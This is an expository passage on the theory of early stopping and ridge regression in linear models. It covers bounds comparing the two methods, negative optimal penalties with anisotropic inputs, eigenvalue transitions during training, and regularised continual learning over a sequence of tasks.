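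Generalised ridge regression penalises different directions by different amounts. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves that a student that starts from zero and stops after any number of ordinary gradient steps is a generalised ridge solution. This holds for almost any learning-rate schedule, meaning the way the step size changes during training. If the steps are so large that the weights overshoot along some direction, the matching penalty there can become negative. Conversely, a single gradient step from zero lands exactly on the ordinary ridge solution if each direction has its own learning rate, 1/(s + λ). Sonthalia and colleagues don't offer this as a practical method, since it requires the eigenvectors of the data, but it shows that ridge and gradient descent differ only in how far they move the weights along each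 direction.

Why, then, does the mismatch cost so little? Moving a fraction f of the way instead of the ideal fraction f* adds

(f − f*)²·[r²/d + σ²/(ns)]

to the error along that direction. A small misjudgement adds very little because it enters as a square. In the example, the student that stops at t = 3.1 has about 11 per cent more error than tuned ridge at strength 1, but only 0.6 per cent more at strength 0.2. Most of the total error sits in the weak directions, where the stopped student is nearly right, so the excess risk is only about 3 per cent higher overall. Advani and Saxe, who include the unavoidable σ² in the comparison, also report a gap of under 3 per cent at this noise level for every ratio they examined. The gap is widest near one example per weight, where the strengths are most spread out.

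In the formula for t(s), the ideal time for each direction grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ², so a student should train for longer when its labels are cleaner. Advani and Saxe found that the best single stopping time follows this pattern reasonably well, and least well around α = 1. At α = 1, the signal term falls in proportion to 1/√t and the noise term grows in proportion to σ²√t, so the best time is proportional to 1/σ² instead of growing logarithmically. If σ² drops from 0.2 to 0.02, the best stopping time goes from 3.1 to about 30 at one example per weight, but only from 4.8 to about 20 at two.

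To estimate the best time in practice, Advani and Saxe put a typical strength into t(s). Sonthalia and colleagues use the average of the non-zero strengths and replace t with the sum of the learning rates so far, so the estimate applies to any learning-rate schedule. They tested it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 1,000 colour photographs, with labels generated by random linear teachers. The estimate was close to the best time for most of the six schedules, and where it wasn't, the risk was still very similar to the risk at the best time.

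The estimate works less well on the running example. At one example per weight it gives t = 1.8, which leads to an excess risk of 0.38 instead of 0.37. At two examples per weight it gives t = 2.4, which leads to 0.18 instead of 0.15. The estimated stopping time is too early because the estimate ignores the weak directions, where there is still something to learn.

The learning-rate schedule also determines whether stopping helps. Sonthalia and colleagues show that if the learning rates sum to infinity, as they do when the rate is constant or falls as 1/k at step k, stopping always lowers the average risk of an unpenalised student with noisy labels. If the rates shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, training stops by itself, possibly before overtraining begins. In the experiment with handwritten digits, an exponentially shrinking rate had this effect.

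### How far behind ridge a stopped student can fall

The figures so far are for one example. Ali and colleagues proved limits that hold in general. They match the two methods by setting λ = 1/t, which is the penalty that early stopping imitates in weak directions. Write x for ts, so that ridge with this λ leaves a fraction 1/(1 + x) of the teacher unlearned and early stopping leaves exp(−x). Two inequalities then settle the matter:

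exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985·x/(1 + x).

The stopped student's signal term is therefore never larger than that of ridge, and the share of the noise it fits is at most 1.2985 times as large. Because errors are squared, its risk is at most 1.2985² = 1.69 times that of ridge. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any fixed teacher and any training inputs, when risk is measured by the squared distance between student and teacher. This equals the excess risk when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. For other inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove the bound on prediction error only on average over teachers.

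It is fairer to compare the methods when each has its own best setting. The stopped student's risk is then between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge, averaged over teachers with equal variance in every direction. The ratio cannot be below 1 in the normal case, because tuned ridge is the best possible method there. Both average risks depend only on variances, so the same limit holds for other distributions. For the upper limit, Ali and colleagues set t = 1/λ* and compare the two errors in each direction. The ratio is largest, at 1.2147, where s is about three times λ*.

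These are worst cases, and actual ratios are usually far smaller. In a simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 weights and equal signal and noise (r² = σ² = 1), Ali and colleagues found that the lowest risk of gradient flow was 1.0036 times the lowest risk of ridge. In the running example at α = 1, the rule λ = 1/t gives a stopping time of t = 5 and an excess risk of 0.381, about 6 per cent above ridge. Matching the two methods by the size of their weights works much better. In the simulation, their risks then differed by at most 0.5 per cent along the whole path. Ali and colleagues left the explanation for this close agreement to future work.

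Many training programs add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. In the limit of small steps, the weights behave like a ball rolling down the loss with friction. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, repeat the comparison with ridge for momentum. Because the weights start from rest, the distance they move at first grows with t² instead of t, so the matching penalty is λ = 2/t². Wang, Zhou and Fu find that the risk of momentum gradient descent is at most 1.54 times that of ridge with the matching penalty, and at most 1.035 times when both methods use their best settings.

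The proof of the tighter bound requires at least as many examples as weights. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave each direction its own friction, close to 2√s, whereas ordinary momentum uses the same friction in every direction. With much heavier friction, the motion becomes a slowed-down gradient flow, for which the known limit is 1.22.

Their simulation also overstates the benefit of momentum. With 1,000 examples, 500 weights and r² = σ² = 1, they report a risk 1.0208 times that of ridge with momentum and 1.0914 times without it. The second figure matches the risk of plain gradient flow at t = 1/λ* = 2, which is not its best stopping time. Stopped at about t = 1.25, plain gradient flow would have a risk only about 2 per cent above ridge, much like the version with momentum.

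### Gradient descent with a penalty

Stark and Steinberger studied whether early stopping can close the remaining gap, using gradient steps of finite size, as in practical training. They found that without a penalty the average error stays strictly above that of tuned ridge unless all the non-zero strengths are equal, so that one stopping time is right for every direction, or the training inputs are all zero. With random inputs the strengths are never exactly equal, but they bunch together when there are very many or very few examples per weight, and the gap is then tiny. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proves that a gap also exists for a kernel model, which is linear regression on non-linear functions of the inputs. No finite stopping time in that model attains the optimum that a positive ridge penalty can reach.

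The remedy is to run gradient descent on the ridge objective. With a penalty λ centred on the starting point, the fraction of the least-squares solution that gradient flow has recovered by time t is

[s/(s + λ)]·[1 − exp(−t(s + λ))].

This fraction rises steadily from zero to s/(s + λ). If λ = λ*, it approaches the ideal fraction from below in every direction, so the average error falls throughout training and converges to that of tuned ridge. If λ is larger than λ*, the error still falls throughout but levels off at a higher value. The student eventually overshoots and overtrains only if λ is smaller than λ*.

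Stark and Steinberger prove the same for gradient descent with a constant step size that is not too large. They simulated a model with 1,000 weights and 500 examples, averaging over 1,000 runs. The error of unpenalised gradient descent fell and then rose, while the error with the best penalty fell towards that of tuned ridge and stayed there. Sonthalia and colleagues independently found the same threshold, and their result also covers varying learning rates. In their formula, the best stopping time goes to infinity as λ approaches λ*.

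Sonthalia and colleagues also suggested that a penalty weaker than λ* combined with early stopping might do better than λ* with full training, but the two had similar risks in their experiment. Stark and Steinberger's lower bound shows that the combination cannot do better on average over teachers, because the bound covers every choice of penalty, step size and number of steps.

The penalty also has a practical advantage. The unpenalised student has to stop at the right moment, and with one example per weight its error is much larger if it trains too long. With λ* the student can train until the time or money runs out. Its slowest directions close their gap at a rate λ*, so with λ* = 0.2 every direction is within 1 per cent of its ridge value by t = 25. Each gradient step takes roughly nd arithmetic operations, and solving the ridge problem exactly takes about nd times the smaller of n and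 d, so gradient descent takes less computation if it needs fewer steps than that smaller number. Stark and Steinberger advise estimating λ* from the data and spending the whole computing budget on training.

The assumptions about the teacher differ between these results. The limits of 1.22 and 1.035 and the results of Stark and Steinberger hold on average over teachers that scatter equally in every direction around the starting point, independently of the inputs and the noise. Sonthalia and colleagues make nearly the same assumption, but state it for the difference between the starting weights and the teacher. Only the bounds of 1.69 and 1.54 on the squared distance between student and teacher hold for each individual teacher.

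The assumption about scatter matters little when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, because a single fixed teacher then behaves like an average one, as it did for ridge. It matters a great deal for other inputs. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the teacher lies along the direction in which the data vary most. Gradient descent learns such a teacher quickly, before fitting much noise in other directions, so early stopping can beat ridge by a wide margin.

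## Inputs that vary more in some directions than others

Most of the results so far assume that inputs have the same variance in every direction, which is rarely true of real data. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and many genes are active at the same time, so the data vary a lot along a few combinations of inputs and very little along most others. With such inputs, it matters which directions the teacher depends on. If it depends mainly on the high-variance directions, the best ridge penalty can be zero or negative, and early stopping can do much better than the best positive penalty.

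The excess risk is now the sum of ve² over all directions, where v is the variance of the inputs along a direction and e is the error in the student's weight there. Each term is what that error adds to the squared prediction error, so the same error adds more in a direction where the inputs vary more. When every variance is 1, the excess risk equals the squared distance between student and teacher, as before.

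### One penalty for unequal directions

For a penalty towards zero, a direction in which the teacher's weight is b needs a penalty of σ²/(nb²), as Krogh and Hertz found. Its strength matters only because one λ has to serve every direction. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, worked out the best compromise for a simplified task, in which the student predicts new noisy labels at the same inputs it trained on. In the notation used here, the best penalty satisfies

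λ = (σ²/n)/B,

where B is an average of b² over the directions that gives a direction of strength s the weight s²/(s + λ)³. Directions with strength near 2λ count most. If the teacher spreads evenly over all d directions, B is r²/d whatever the strengths are, and the formula returns the familiar λ* = σ²d/(nr²). Otherwise the best penalty depends on which directions hold the teacher.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with σ² = 1, and 1,000 directions, one of strength 1 and 999 of strength 0.01. If the teacher has squared size 1 and is spread evenly across the directions, the best penalty is 1. If it has the same size but lies entirely along the strong direction, the best penalty is about 0.1. The best penalty for the strong direction alone would be 0.001, and for the other 999, which contain only noise, it would be infinite.

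Since λ appears on both sides of the formula, Timmermans and Alvarez solve it by repeated substitution, which they prove converges when the noise is small enough. In practice they first estimate the teacher and the noise from one or two ridge fits. On synthetic data, their method also came close to the best possible error on new inputs. It did better than an estimate of λ* when there were many weights per example and a lot of noise.

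If the labels contain noise, some positive penalty always beats no penalty in this simplified task. The same is true for new inputs when examples outnumber weights, but when weights outnumber examples, there may be no positive penalty that helps.

### Weak directions as a built-in penalty

With equal-variance inputs, directions that happened to be weak in the training set caused the peak in double descent. When weak directions far outnumber examples, they have the opposite effect and act like a penalty on the student's weights. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) proved this for a simple case in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*. They took an ordinary regression problem and added q inputs of pure random noise, each with variance V/q, for a total added variance of V. They then fitted all the weights without a penalty, choosing the smallest weights that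 reproduce the training labels. As q grows, the result converges to ridge regression on the original inputs.

The proof is short. The smallest weights that fit the labels exactly are

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where XXᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns that contains the products of every pair of training inputs. The added noise inputs contribute a further sum of q products to each entry. On the diagonal, each example is multiplied by itself and the sum approaches V. Elsewhere the products are as often positive as negative and their sum approaches zero. The table therefore becomes XXᵀ + V·I, where I is the identity matrix, and the weights on the original inputs become Xᵀ(XXᵀ + V·I)⁻¹y. That is the ridge solution with λ = V/n. On new data, the weights on the noise inputs contribute nothing in the limit, because the noise there is unrelated to the noise in the training set.

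The student thus uses the weak inputs to fit part of each label, including part of the label noise, which leaves less to fit with the useful inputs. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 useful inputs, about 200 noise inputs were enough to bring the error very close to that of ridge regression.

If the weak directions already supply a penalty, an explicit one adds to it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) puts it as a subtraction, which here reads

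best explicit penalty = best total penalty − built-in penalty.

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) considers useful inputs of equal variance alongside noise inputs, which act as an additional penalty. The best total penalty is the usual λ*, so when the noise inputs supply more than λ*, the best explicit penalty is negative, which undoes the excess shrinkage.

### A teacher along the strongest direction

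Kobak and colleagues also built a model that has weak directions without adding them artificially. Each of the d inputs is the sum of an independent part with variance 1 and a shared part with variance 0.1, so all the inputs have a small positive correlation with each other. The inputs have variance 1 + 0.1d along the direction in which all of them rise together, and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The teacher gives every input the same weight, so in the terms used here, the mean teacher is non-zero and points exactly along the strongest direction, and the teacher variance is zero.

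Kobak and colleagues trained students on 64 examples, with σ² = 1 and a teacher whose output has variance 10. The best penalty was clearly positive with 50 or 75 inputs and negative with about 600 or more. With 1,000 inputs it was −150 for their loss, which is not divided by n, or −2.3 in the units used here.

With 1,000 inputs, the strong direction has variance 101 and the teacher's squared weight along it is 10/101, or about 0.1. If this direction were the only one, the best penalty would be about 0.16. But the 999 weak directions have a total variance of 999, which acts as a built-in penalty of about 999/64 = 15.6, so the student shrinks its estimate of the teacher's weight far too much even without an explicit penalty.

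Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derived an exact formula for the error on new inputs when weights outnumber examples. It holds for large n and d and allows both the inputs and the teacher to favour some directions. The results below apply the formula to this example to show how much a negative penalty helps.

| Penalty λ | Share of the teacher's weight recovered | Error from the unlearned part of the teacher | Error from fitting through weak directions | Excess risk |
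|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| −2.3 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 87% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 2.3 | 85% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 15.6 | 76% | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The formula puts the minimum near λ = −2.3, in agreement with the simulation. The built-in penalty is about a hundred times too strong for the teacher's direction, but a negative penalty can cancel only part of it. The number of weak directions is large but finite, so the student still fits some noise through them, and it fits more as the total penalty falls. The best negative penalty therefore lowers the excess risk by only about 5 per cent compared with no penalty. In practice, avoiding a positive penalty matters more, since λ = 15.6 more than doubles the excess risk.

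A negative penalty makes the ridge filter s/(s + λ) greater than 1, so the student overshoots the training labels. If −λ reaches the smallest non-zero strength, roughly 9 in this example, both the filter and the error become infinite.

The best penalty is negative here only because it pulls towards zero instead of towards the mean teacher. If the penalty pulls towards the mean teacher, and teachers are scattered equally in all directions around that mean, the best penalty is again λ*, which is positive whatever the inputs are.

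### When the best penalty is negative

Wu and Xu give general conditions for a penalty towards zero when weights outnumber examples. They describe each direction by the variance of the inputs along it and the teacher's average squared weight there, which includes both the mean teacher and the scatter around it.

The noise part of the error always falls as the penalty increases. The part due to the unlearned teacher depends on how the teacher's squared weight in each direction relates to the input variance there. If the squared weight tends to be larger in the stronger directions, any positive penalty increases this part, so with clean labels the best λ is negative. If it tends to be larger in the weaker directions, the best λ is positive even without label noise. This is because a few examples can't determine a teacher spread over many weak directions, so the part the student misses acts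 much like label noise, which shrinkage helps reduce. If squared weight and variance are unrelated, the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the average squared weight, in suitable units, as for an evenly spread teacher.

With an aligned teacher and noisy labels, the sign of the best penalty depends on whether the alignment or the noise has the larger effect. In one example, inputs have variance 5 in a quarter of the directions and 1 in the rest, and the teacher's average squared weight follows the same pattern. By Wu and Xu's formula for the slope of the error, the best penalty with two weights per example is negative if the noise variance is below about 2 per cent of the variance of the teacher's output. With ten weights per example, the limit rises to about 24 per cent. Extra weights therefore strengthen the built-in penalty enough to make an explicit one unnecessary even when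 labels are fairly noisy. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* likewise finds that the best penalty can be zero or negative in high-dimensional problems with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio.

When examples outnumber weights, Wu and Xu prove that the best penalty is never negative.

Another remedy is to penalise directions unequally. Wu and Xu show that, among penalties aligned with the input directions, the best one penalises each direction in inverse proportion to the teacher's average squared weight there. The input variances and the noise affect only the overall strength λ. Konobeev and colleagues found a similar rule for Gaussian teachers, but their penalty pulls towards the mean teacher and uses only the scatter around it. Their version is preferable when the mean is known, because it also takes the signs of the teacher's weights into account. If neither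 the mean nor the scatter is known, one can try penalties proportional to powers of the input variances and choose among them by cross-validation. Such choices often beat ordinary ridge in Wu and Xu's experiments.

It is less clear how often real data behave like this. Kobak and colleagues used the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. When they used 50 randomly chosen genes, the best penalty was clearly positive for every measurement. When they used all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as good as the best for four others. They tried only positive penalties here, so the experiment supports a best penalty near zero but cannot show whether it is negative.

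Kobak and colleagues found that the best penalty was negative, −80 in their units, for predicting the value of a handwritten digit from 2,000 random non-linear features of its image. But this was an average over the 80 of 100 training sets whose strengths stayed well away from zero. In the other 20, the error became very large at some negative penalties. They think partial alignment is plausible in real data because principal component regression, which discards the weak directions, often predicts well.

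### Why gradient descent can beat the best ridge penalty

Early stopping also has an advantage over ridge when the teacher lies in the strong directions. With the two methods matched by t = 1/λ, as before, the share of the teacher that gradient descent leaves unlearned falls exponentially with a direction's strength, while the share that ridge leaves falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the strength. At strength 10λ, ridge leaves 1/11 of the teacher unlearned and gradient descent leaves 1/22,000. The resulting error depends on the squares of these fractions, so it is millions of times larger for ridge in this direction. The two methods differ far less in how much noise they fit.

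Ridge could learn the strong direction better with a smaller λ, but that would also admit more noise in all the weak directions. Gradient descent learns the strong direction almost completely before it makes much progress in the weak ones.

In the earlier example with one strong direction and 999 weak ones, where the teacher lies entirely along the strong one, the best ridge penalty gives an excess risk of 0.0173 at the training inputs. Gradient descent stopped at its best time, about 3.9, gives 0.0028, about a sixth of that.

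Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, extended the comparison to new inputs and any number of weights, a general case that Ali and colleagues had left open. They consider well-specified linear problems, in which the average label is a linear function of the inputs. For every such problem and every λ ≥ 0, including the best one, they prove that some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk of at most a constant times that of ridge.

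The proof matches gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression at penalty λ = 1/t. It also shows that the weak directions add the same built-in penalty to both methods. If there are so many weak directions that ridge regression fails to learn, gradient descent can stop at t = 0 and do no worse than a student with zero weights.

The theorem requires the inputs, once rescaled to equal variance, to have independent components with thin tails. It also limits how large the teacher's signal can be compared with the noise. Wu and colleagues average over random signs of the teacher's weights for technical reasons, but fix the squared weight in each direction. They do not calculate the constant, which can be larger than the 1.69 that Ali and colleagues proved for evenly spread teachers. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gap does not grow with n, but early stopping may still be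 a poor substitute for ridge on a particular data set.

Ridge has no such guarantee relative to gradient descent, and it can fall further and further behind as n grows. Suppose the inputs have variance i⁻² along the i-th direction and the teacher's squared weights fall slightly faster than i⁻⁷, so that nearly all of the teacher lies in the first few directions. For this class of problems, the excess risk of gradient descent with a suitable stopping time falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9), which is the best rate any method can guarantee for the whole class. Ridge with its best penalty cannot guarantee a faster rate than n^(−4/5). If the constants multiplying these two rates were equal, ridge would have 3.4 times the excess risk of gradient descent at a million examples.

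Concentrating the teacher further makes the error of gradient descent fall faster as the sample grows, but it doesn't improve the rate for ridge. Statisticians call this the saturation effect. In this example, the two methods have the same guaranteed rate when the teacher is spread more evenly, with squared weights falling no faster than about i⁻³.

Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent only with penalties of zero or more. They conjecture that it would keep up with negative penalties too if its steps were large enough for the weights to overshoot and oscillate. Sonthalia and colleagues find that overshooting steps correspond to negative penalties in some directions, which makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

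### Two averages over teachers

When teachers are spread evenly over all directions, no method beats tuned ridge on average, and gradient descent stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times ridge's error. This is consistent with the advantage of gradient descent, which occurs with different teachers.

With the same 1,000 directions and an evenly spread teacher, the excess risk at the training inputs is 0.01039 with the best ridge penalty and 0.01040 with the best stopping time. When the teacher lies along the strong direction, the excess risk is 0.0173 with ridge and 0.0028 with early stopping. An evenly spread teacher has on average a thousandth of its squared size in the strong direction, so teachers for which early stopping does much better hardly affect the average.

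Wu and colleagues' theorem also covers the teachers that Stark and Steinberger had to exclude, those aligned with the very strongest or weakest directions, but it contains an unspecified constant.

Which of the two averages matters depends on the task. If the strong directions are no more informative than the others, an explicit penalty is the safer choice. If the main patterns of variation in the inputs probably also drive the labels, early stopping is unlikely to do much worse than an explicit penalty and sometimes does much better. For a student that starts at the mean teacher, only the scatter of teachers around that mean matters, and if the scatter is even across directions, ridge again does better.

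### When a single pass over the data does better

Wu and colleagues also compared gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent that uses each example exactly once. A single pass limits the amount of training, and the steps must stay small enough to keep the student stable, so its weights hardly change in directions with a variance much below log(n)/n.

This is a disadvantage when the teacher depends heavily on directions in which the inputs vary little. For such a teacher, if the input variance in the i-th direction is i⁻², the guaranteed excess risk falls as n^(−1/3) for gradient descent but only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, for the single pass.

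Wu and colleagues also found problems where the built-in penalty causes the reverse outcome. One direction has variance n^(−0.9) and contains the whole teacher, which is scaled so that its output has variance 1. At least n² other directions have a total variance of about 1, which creates a built-in penalty of about 1/n. Gradient descent therefore leaves a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the teacher unlearned, and its excess risk cannot fall faster than n^(−0.2), however long it trains and even if the labels contain no noise. With a single pass through the data, the excess risk falls as log(n)/n.

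The difference comes from reusing examples. A student trained repeatedly on the same examples can use its weights on the weak directions to fit the part of each label that the important weight leaves unexplained. Its training error is then zero, and the important weight stops moving towards the teacher's value. A student trained only on new examples can't reduce its error this way, because the next example has different values along the weak directions. Its errors therefore keep moving the important weight towards the teacher's value.

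The example describes what happens at very large n. The amount of training the strong direction receives in one pass grows only as n^0.1 divided by a logarithm, and n^0.1 is only about 4 at a million examples. At practical sizes, a single pass would leave most of the teacher unlearned.

Wu and colleagues also show that gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than a single pass when the input variances fall quickly, without a long tail of weak directions that together hold much of the variance. Variances that fall as i^(−a) with a > 1 meet this condition. Making several full passes through the data would combine the two methods, since the first pass is the single pass and many passes with tiny steps approach gradient descent. Whether this can beat the better of the two is an open question.

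### A signal that appears and then disappears

In the examples above, a strong direction helps because the teacher lies in it. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, found that differences in strength between directions can make the stopping time matter even when the teacher is spread evenly across them.

In this model, the student predicts N numbers from N inputs, so its weights form an N × N matrix. The teacher is the matrix θvvᵀ, where v is a single direction and θ is the strength of the signal. The student starts from random weights and learns from noisy labels by gradient flow. It learns quickly along half of the input directions and slowly along the other half, a hundred times more slowly in the main example.

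Someone who sees only the student's weights can partly recover v if the teacher's signal is strong enough. Coeurdoux and colleagues add the table of weights to its own transpose, which makes it symmetric, and calculate the eigenvalues. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. A strong enough signal adds one eigenvalue outside the band, and its eigenvector points partly along v. If the signal is too weak, the extra eigenvalue disappears into the band and its eigenvector carries no information about v. Mathematicians call this change a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

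The width of the band changes during training. At first the student's random starting weights dominate, and the teacher contributes little. By t = 5, the student has recovered 99 per cent of the teacher in the fast directions and 5 per cent in the slow ones. The fitted noise has a relative size of 1.0 in the fast directions, where it will grow no further, and 0.5 in the slow ones. The noise in the slow directions reaches 6.3 by t = 100 and eventually 10. The teacher's part of the weights keeps growing, but the band of noise widens until it covers the teacher's eigenvalue.

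If θ is small, the teacher's eigenvalue never leaves the band; if θ is large, it leaves and stays outside; and for values in between, it is outside only for a limited period of training. When there are as many examples as inputs, the eigenvalue never leaves the band if θ is below 1.69. Solving the paper's equation for unlimited training gives a second threshold of about 6.6, above which the eigenvalue stays outside however long training continues. In simulations with N = 500 and θ = 6, which lies between the two thresholds, the eigenvalue left the band and later returned to it. The eigenvector matched v best at a time between these two events.

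Coeurdoux and colleagues state the three outcomes as a conjecture, which their calculations support but do not prove in general. If all directions are equally fast, the intermediate outcome disappears, and a teacher that has become visible stays visible. Unlike in the previous section, chance cannot make some directions weaker than others, because Coeurdoux and colleagues fix the strengths exactly.

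Fewer examples make the period shorter and raise the thresholds. With one example per hundred inputs, no stopping time reveals the signal unless its strength is at least about 41. Some directions then have no data, so the student's random starting weights in those directions never change and add noise.

Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the link between the leading eigenvector and the test error to future work, so the best time for finding the teacher's direction v may not be the time of lowest test error. They add a sharp threshold to the earlier results. The information about v in the leading eigenvector falls to zero at a definite time, whereas the linear model's error rises gradually after the best stopping time.

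The effect also appeared in several variants of the model. When the strengths followed a continuous power law, signals of 2 and 3 were visible only for a while, but a signal of 10 remained visible. In a two-layer network with a non-linear step between the layers, the teacher's eigenvalue left the band in both layers at the same time and later returned in both. In a small attention model, only one of the three weight tables behaved this way, the one that enters the output linearly. Another had eigenvalues outside the band whose eigenvectors were unrelated to the teacher, so an isolated eigenvalue does not by itself show that a network has learned the rule.

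## A sequence of teachers drawn around a common mean

In continual learning, a student learns a series of tasks, each without the data from the others, perhaps because of privacy rules or storage costs. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the student learned from earlier ones. A common defence is to penalise moving away from the weights the student had before the task began. Karpel and colleagues worked out how strong this penalty should be when the teachers vary around a common mean, and Karpel and Soudry did the same for early stopping.

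### The model

There are T tasks, each with n new examples and its own teacher. The teachers are independent draws from a distribution with mean w̄ and total variance r², which is the trace of the covariance matrix Σ in the two papers. Task i has the labels yᵢ = Xᵢw*ᵢ + zᵢ, with inputs of variance 1 in every direction and label noise of variance σ². The student starts at w0, and its weights after task i minimise

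(1/2n)‖Xᵢw − yᵢ‖² + (λ/2)‖w − wᵢ₋₁‖².

This is ridge regression with a reference point that moves. The solution is the recursion

wᵢ = (XᵢᵀXᵢ/n + λI)⁻¹(Xᵢᵀyᵢ/n + λwᵢ₋₁).

The student keeps a fraction λ/(s + λ) of its old weight in a direction of strength s, where the penalty λ is the same for every task.

Karpel and colleagues measure the loss after T tasks as the squared distance between the final weights and each task's teacher, averaged over the T tasks. Because the teachers differ, even a student that ends exactly at w̄ has an expected loss of r².

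### How error passes from one task to the next

Let Pᵢ = λ(XᵢᵀXᵢ/n + λI)⁻¹, the matrix that determines how much of the old weights the student keeps. Subtracting w̄ from both sides of the recursion gives

wᵢ − w̄ = Pᵢ(wᵢ₋₁ − w̄) + (I − Pᵢ)(w*ᵢ − w̄) + fitted noise.

The student's new error therefore consists of what remains of its old error, part of the new teacher's deviation from the mean, and some label noise. The teacher's deviation and the noise are independent of the old error and have mean zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of the expected squares of the three parts.

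The inputs of each task are new, so Pᵢ is independent of everything the student learned before. When n and d are large, the averages of Pᵢ and Pᵢ² are simply the numbers k₁ and k₂ times the identity matrix:

k₁ = average of λ/(s + λ), and k₂ = average of [λ/(s + λ)]².

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives both in closed form. With D = √[(αλ)² + 2αλ(1 + α) + (1 − α)²],

k₁ = ½(1 − α − αλ + D),
k₂ = ½(1 − α + [αλ(1 + α) + (1 − α)²]/D).

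Each task multiplies the student's expected squared distance from w̄ by k₂, then adds σ²c for label noise and r²(1 − 2k₁ + k₂) for the teacher's deviation, where c = (k₁ − k₂)/(αλ). Summing these contributions over T tasks gives a loss with three parts:

- label noise: σ²c·(1 − k₂^T)/(1 − k₂)
- teacher scale: k₂^T·‖w̄ − w0‖²
- teacher variance: r²·[1 + (1 − 2k₁ + k₂)(1 − k₂^T)/(1 − k₂) − (2/T)(1 − k₁^T)]

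The teacher-scale part is the portion of the distance from the starting point to the mean teacher that the student has not yet covered. In the teacher-variance part, the 1 is the unavoidable r², the middle term is the scatter the student picks up from individual teachers, and the last term is a small reduction because the student is evaluated on the same teachers it learned from.

Both papers print 1 − 2k₁^T where the last term here has 1 − k₁^T, which looks like a slip. With an infinite penalty the student stays at w0, so its loss must be ‖w̄ − w0‖² + r², and only 1 − k₁^T gives that value. The difference disappears as T grows, so it does not affect the results on long sequences.

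Karpel and colleagues also derive the loss for any fixed sequence of teachers. One part of it is the average squared distance between the last teacher and all the others, so if the order can be chosen, it helps to finish with the most typical task, the one whose teacher is closest to the average.

### The best fixed penalty

With a strong penalty, each task moves the student only slightly, and the formulas simplify. The squared distance between the student and the mean teacher is then approximately

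exp(−2T/λ)·‖w̄ − w0‖² + V/(2αλ), where V = σ² + (1 + α)r².

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it grows with λ. The second term, the error from noise and teacher scatter, shrinks with λ, because a strong penalty makes the student average over more tasks. Its size is what one would get from averaging about 2λ separate tasks with equal weight. Setting the slope to zero gives the best penalty:

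λ ≈ 2T / ln(4αT‖w̄ − w0‖²/V).

The best penalty thus grows as T/ln T. A larger penalty lets the student average over more of the tasks, but it also slows the decay of the starting error. That error must fall to about the size of the remaining noise, which is proportional to 1/T, so 2T/λ must be about ln T.

The best penalty gets stronger as tasks accumulate, because its reference point is an increasingly reliable estimate based on all the earlier tasks. With a single teacher, the reference point was a fixed guess, so the best penalty weakened as examples gradually replaced that guess.

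Karpel and colleagues prove that the formula is correct to within any chosen percentage once T is large enough. They rule out penalties that grow much more slowly than T, because the loss is then almost the same as after infinitely many tasks, where it always falls as λ increases. They also rule out penalties that grow faster than T, because the student then hardly leaves its starting point. For the range in between, they expand the loss in powers of 1/λ.

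V compares teacher variance with label noise. A teacher that deviates from the mean shifts every label by x·(w*ᵢ − w̄), which has variance r². This shift does more harm than label noise of the same variance because it depends on the inputs, so the student can learn it as if it were a real pattern. With 0.6 examples per weight, a teacher variance of 1 does as much harm as label noise with a variance of 1.6.

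Suppose α = 0.6, σ² = 1 and r² = 1, the student starts at zero, and the mean teacher has squared size 1. Then V = 2.6, and the formula gives a best penalty of 44 for 100 tasks and 293 for 1,000 tasks (26.5 and 176 in the units of Karpel and colleagues). Minimising the full loss gives 41 for 100 tasks, so the approximation is already good. It is poor for 10 tasks, where the formula gives 9 but the best penalty is about 6.6.

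At the best penalty, the student's squared distance from the mean teacher is 0.060 after 100 tasks and 0.0085 after 1,000. A student that stored every example and fitted them all together by least squares would reach about V/(αT), or 0.043 and 0.0043. Not keeping the data therefore makes the squared distance about 40 per cent larger at 100 tasks and about twice as large at 1,000. The relative difference grows because a fixed penalty gives recent tasks more weight than early ones.

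The student's weights can then serve as the centre of a penalty for learning one new task. After 100 tasks, this gives an excess risk of 0.78 on the new task with the best λ, compared with 1.32 for a penalty centred on zero.

### The best step size

Minimising the penalised loss exactly for every task can be expensive. A cheaper method is to take N gradient steps of size γ on each task's unpenalised loss, starting from the previous weights. Karpel and Soudry show that the loss has the same form as before, except that the student now keeps a share (1 − γs)^N of its old weight in a direction of strength s. For long sequences, the best step size is

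γ ≈ ln(4αT‖w̄ − w0‖²/V) / (2NT),

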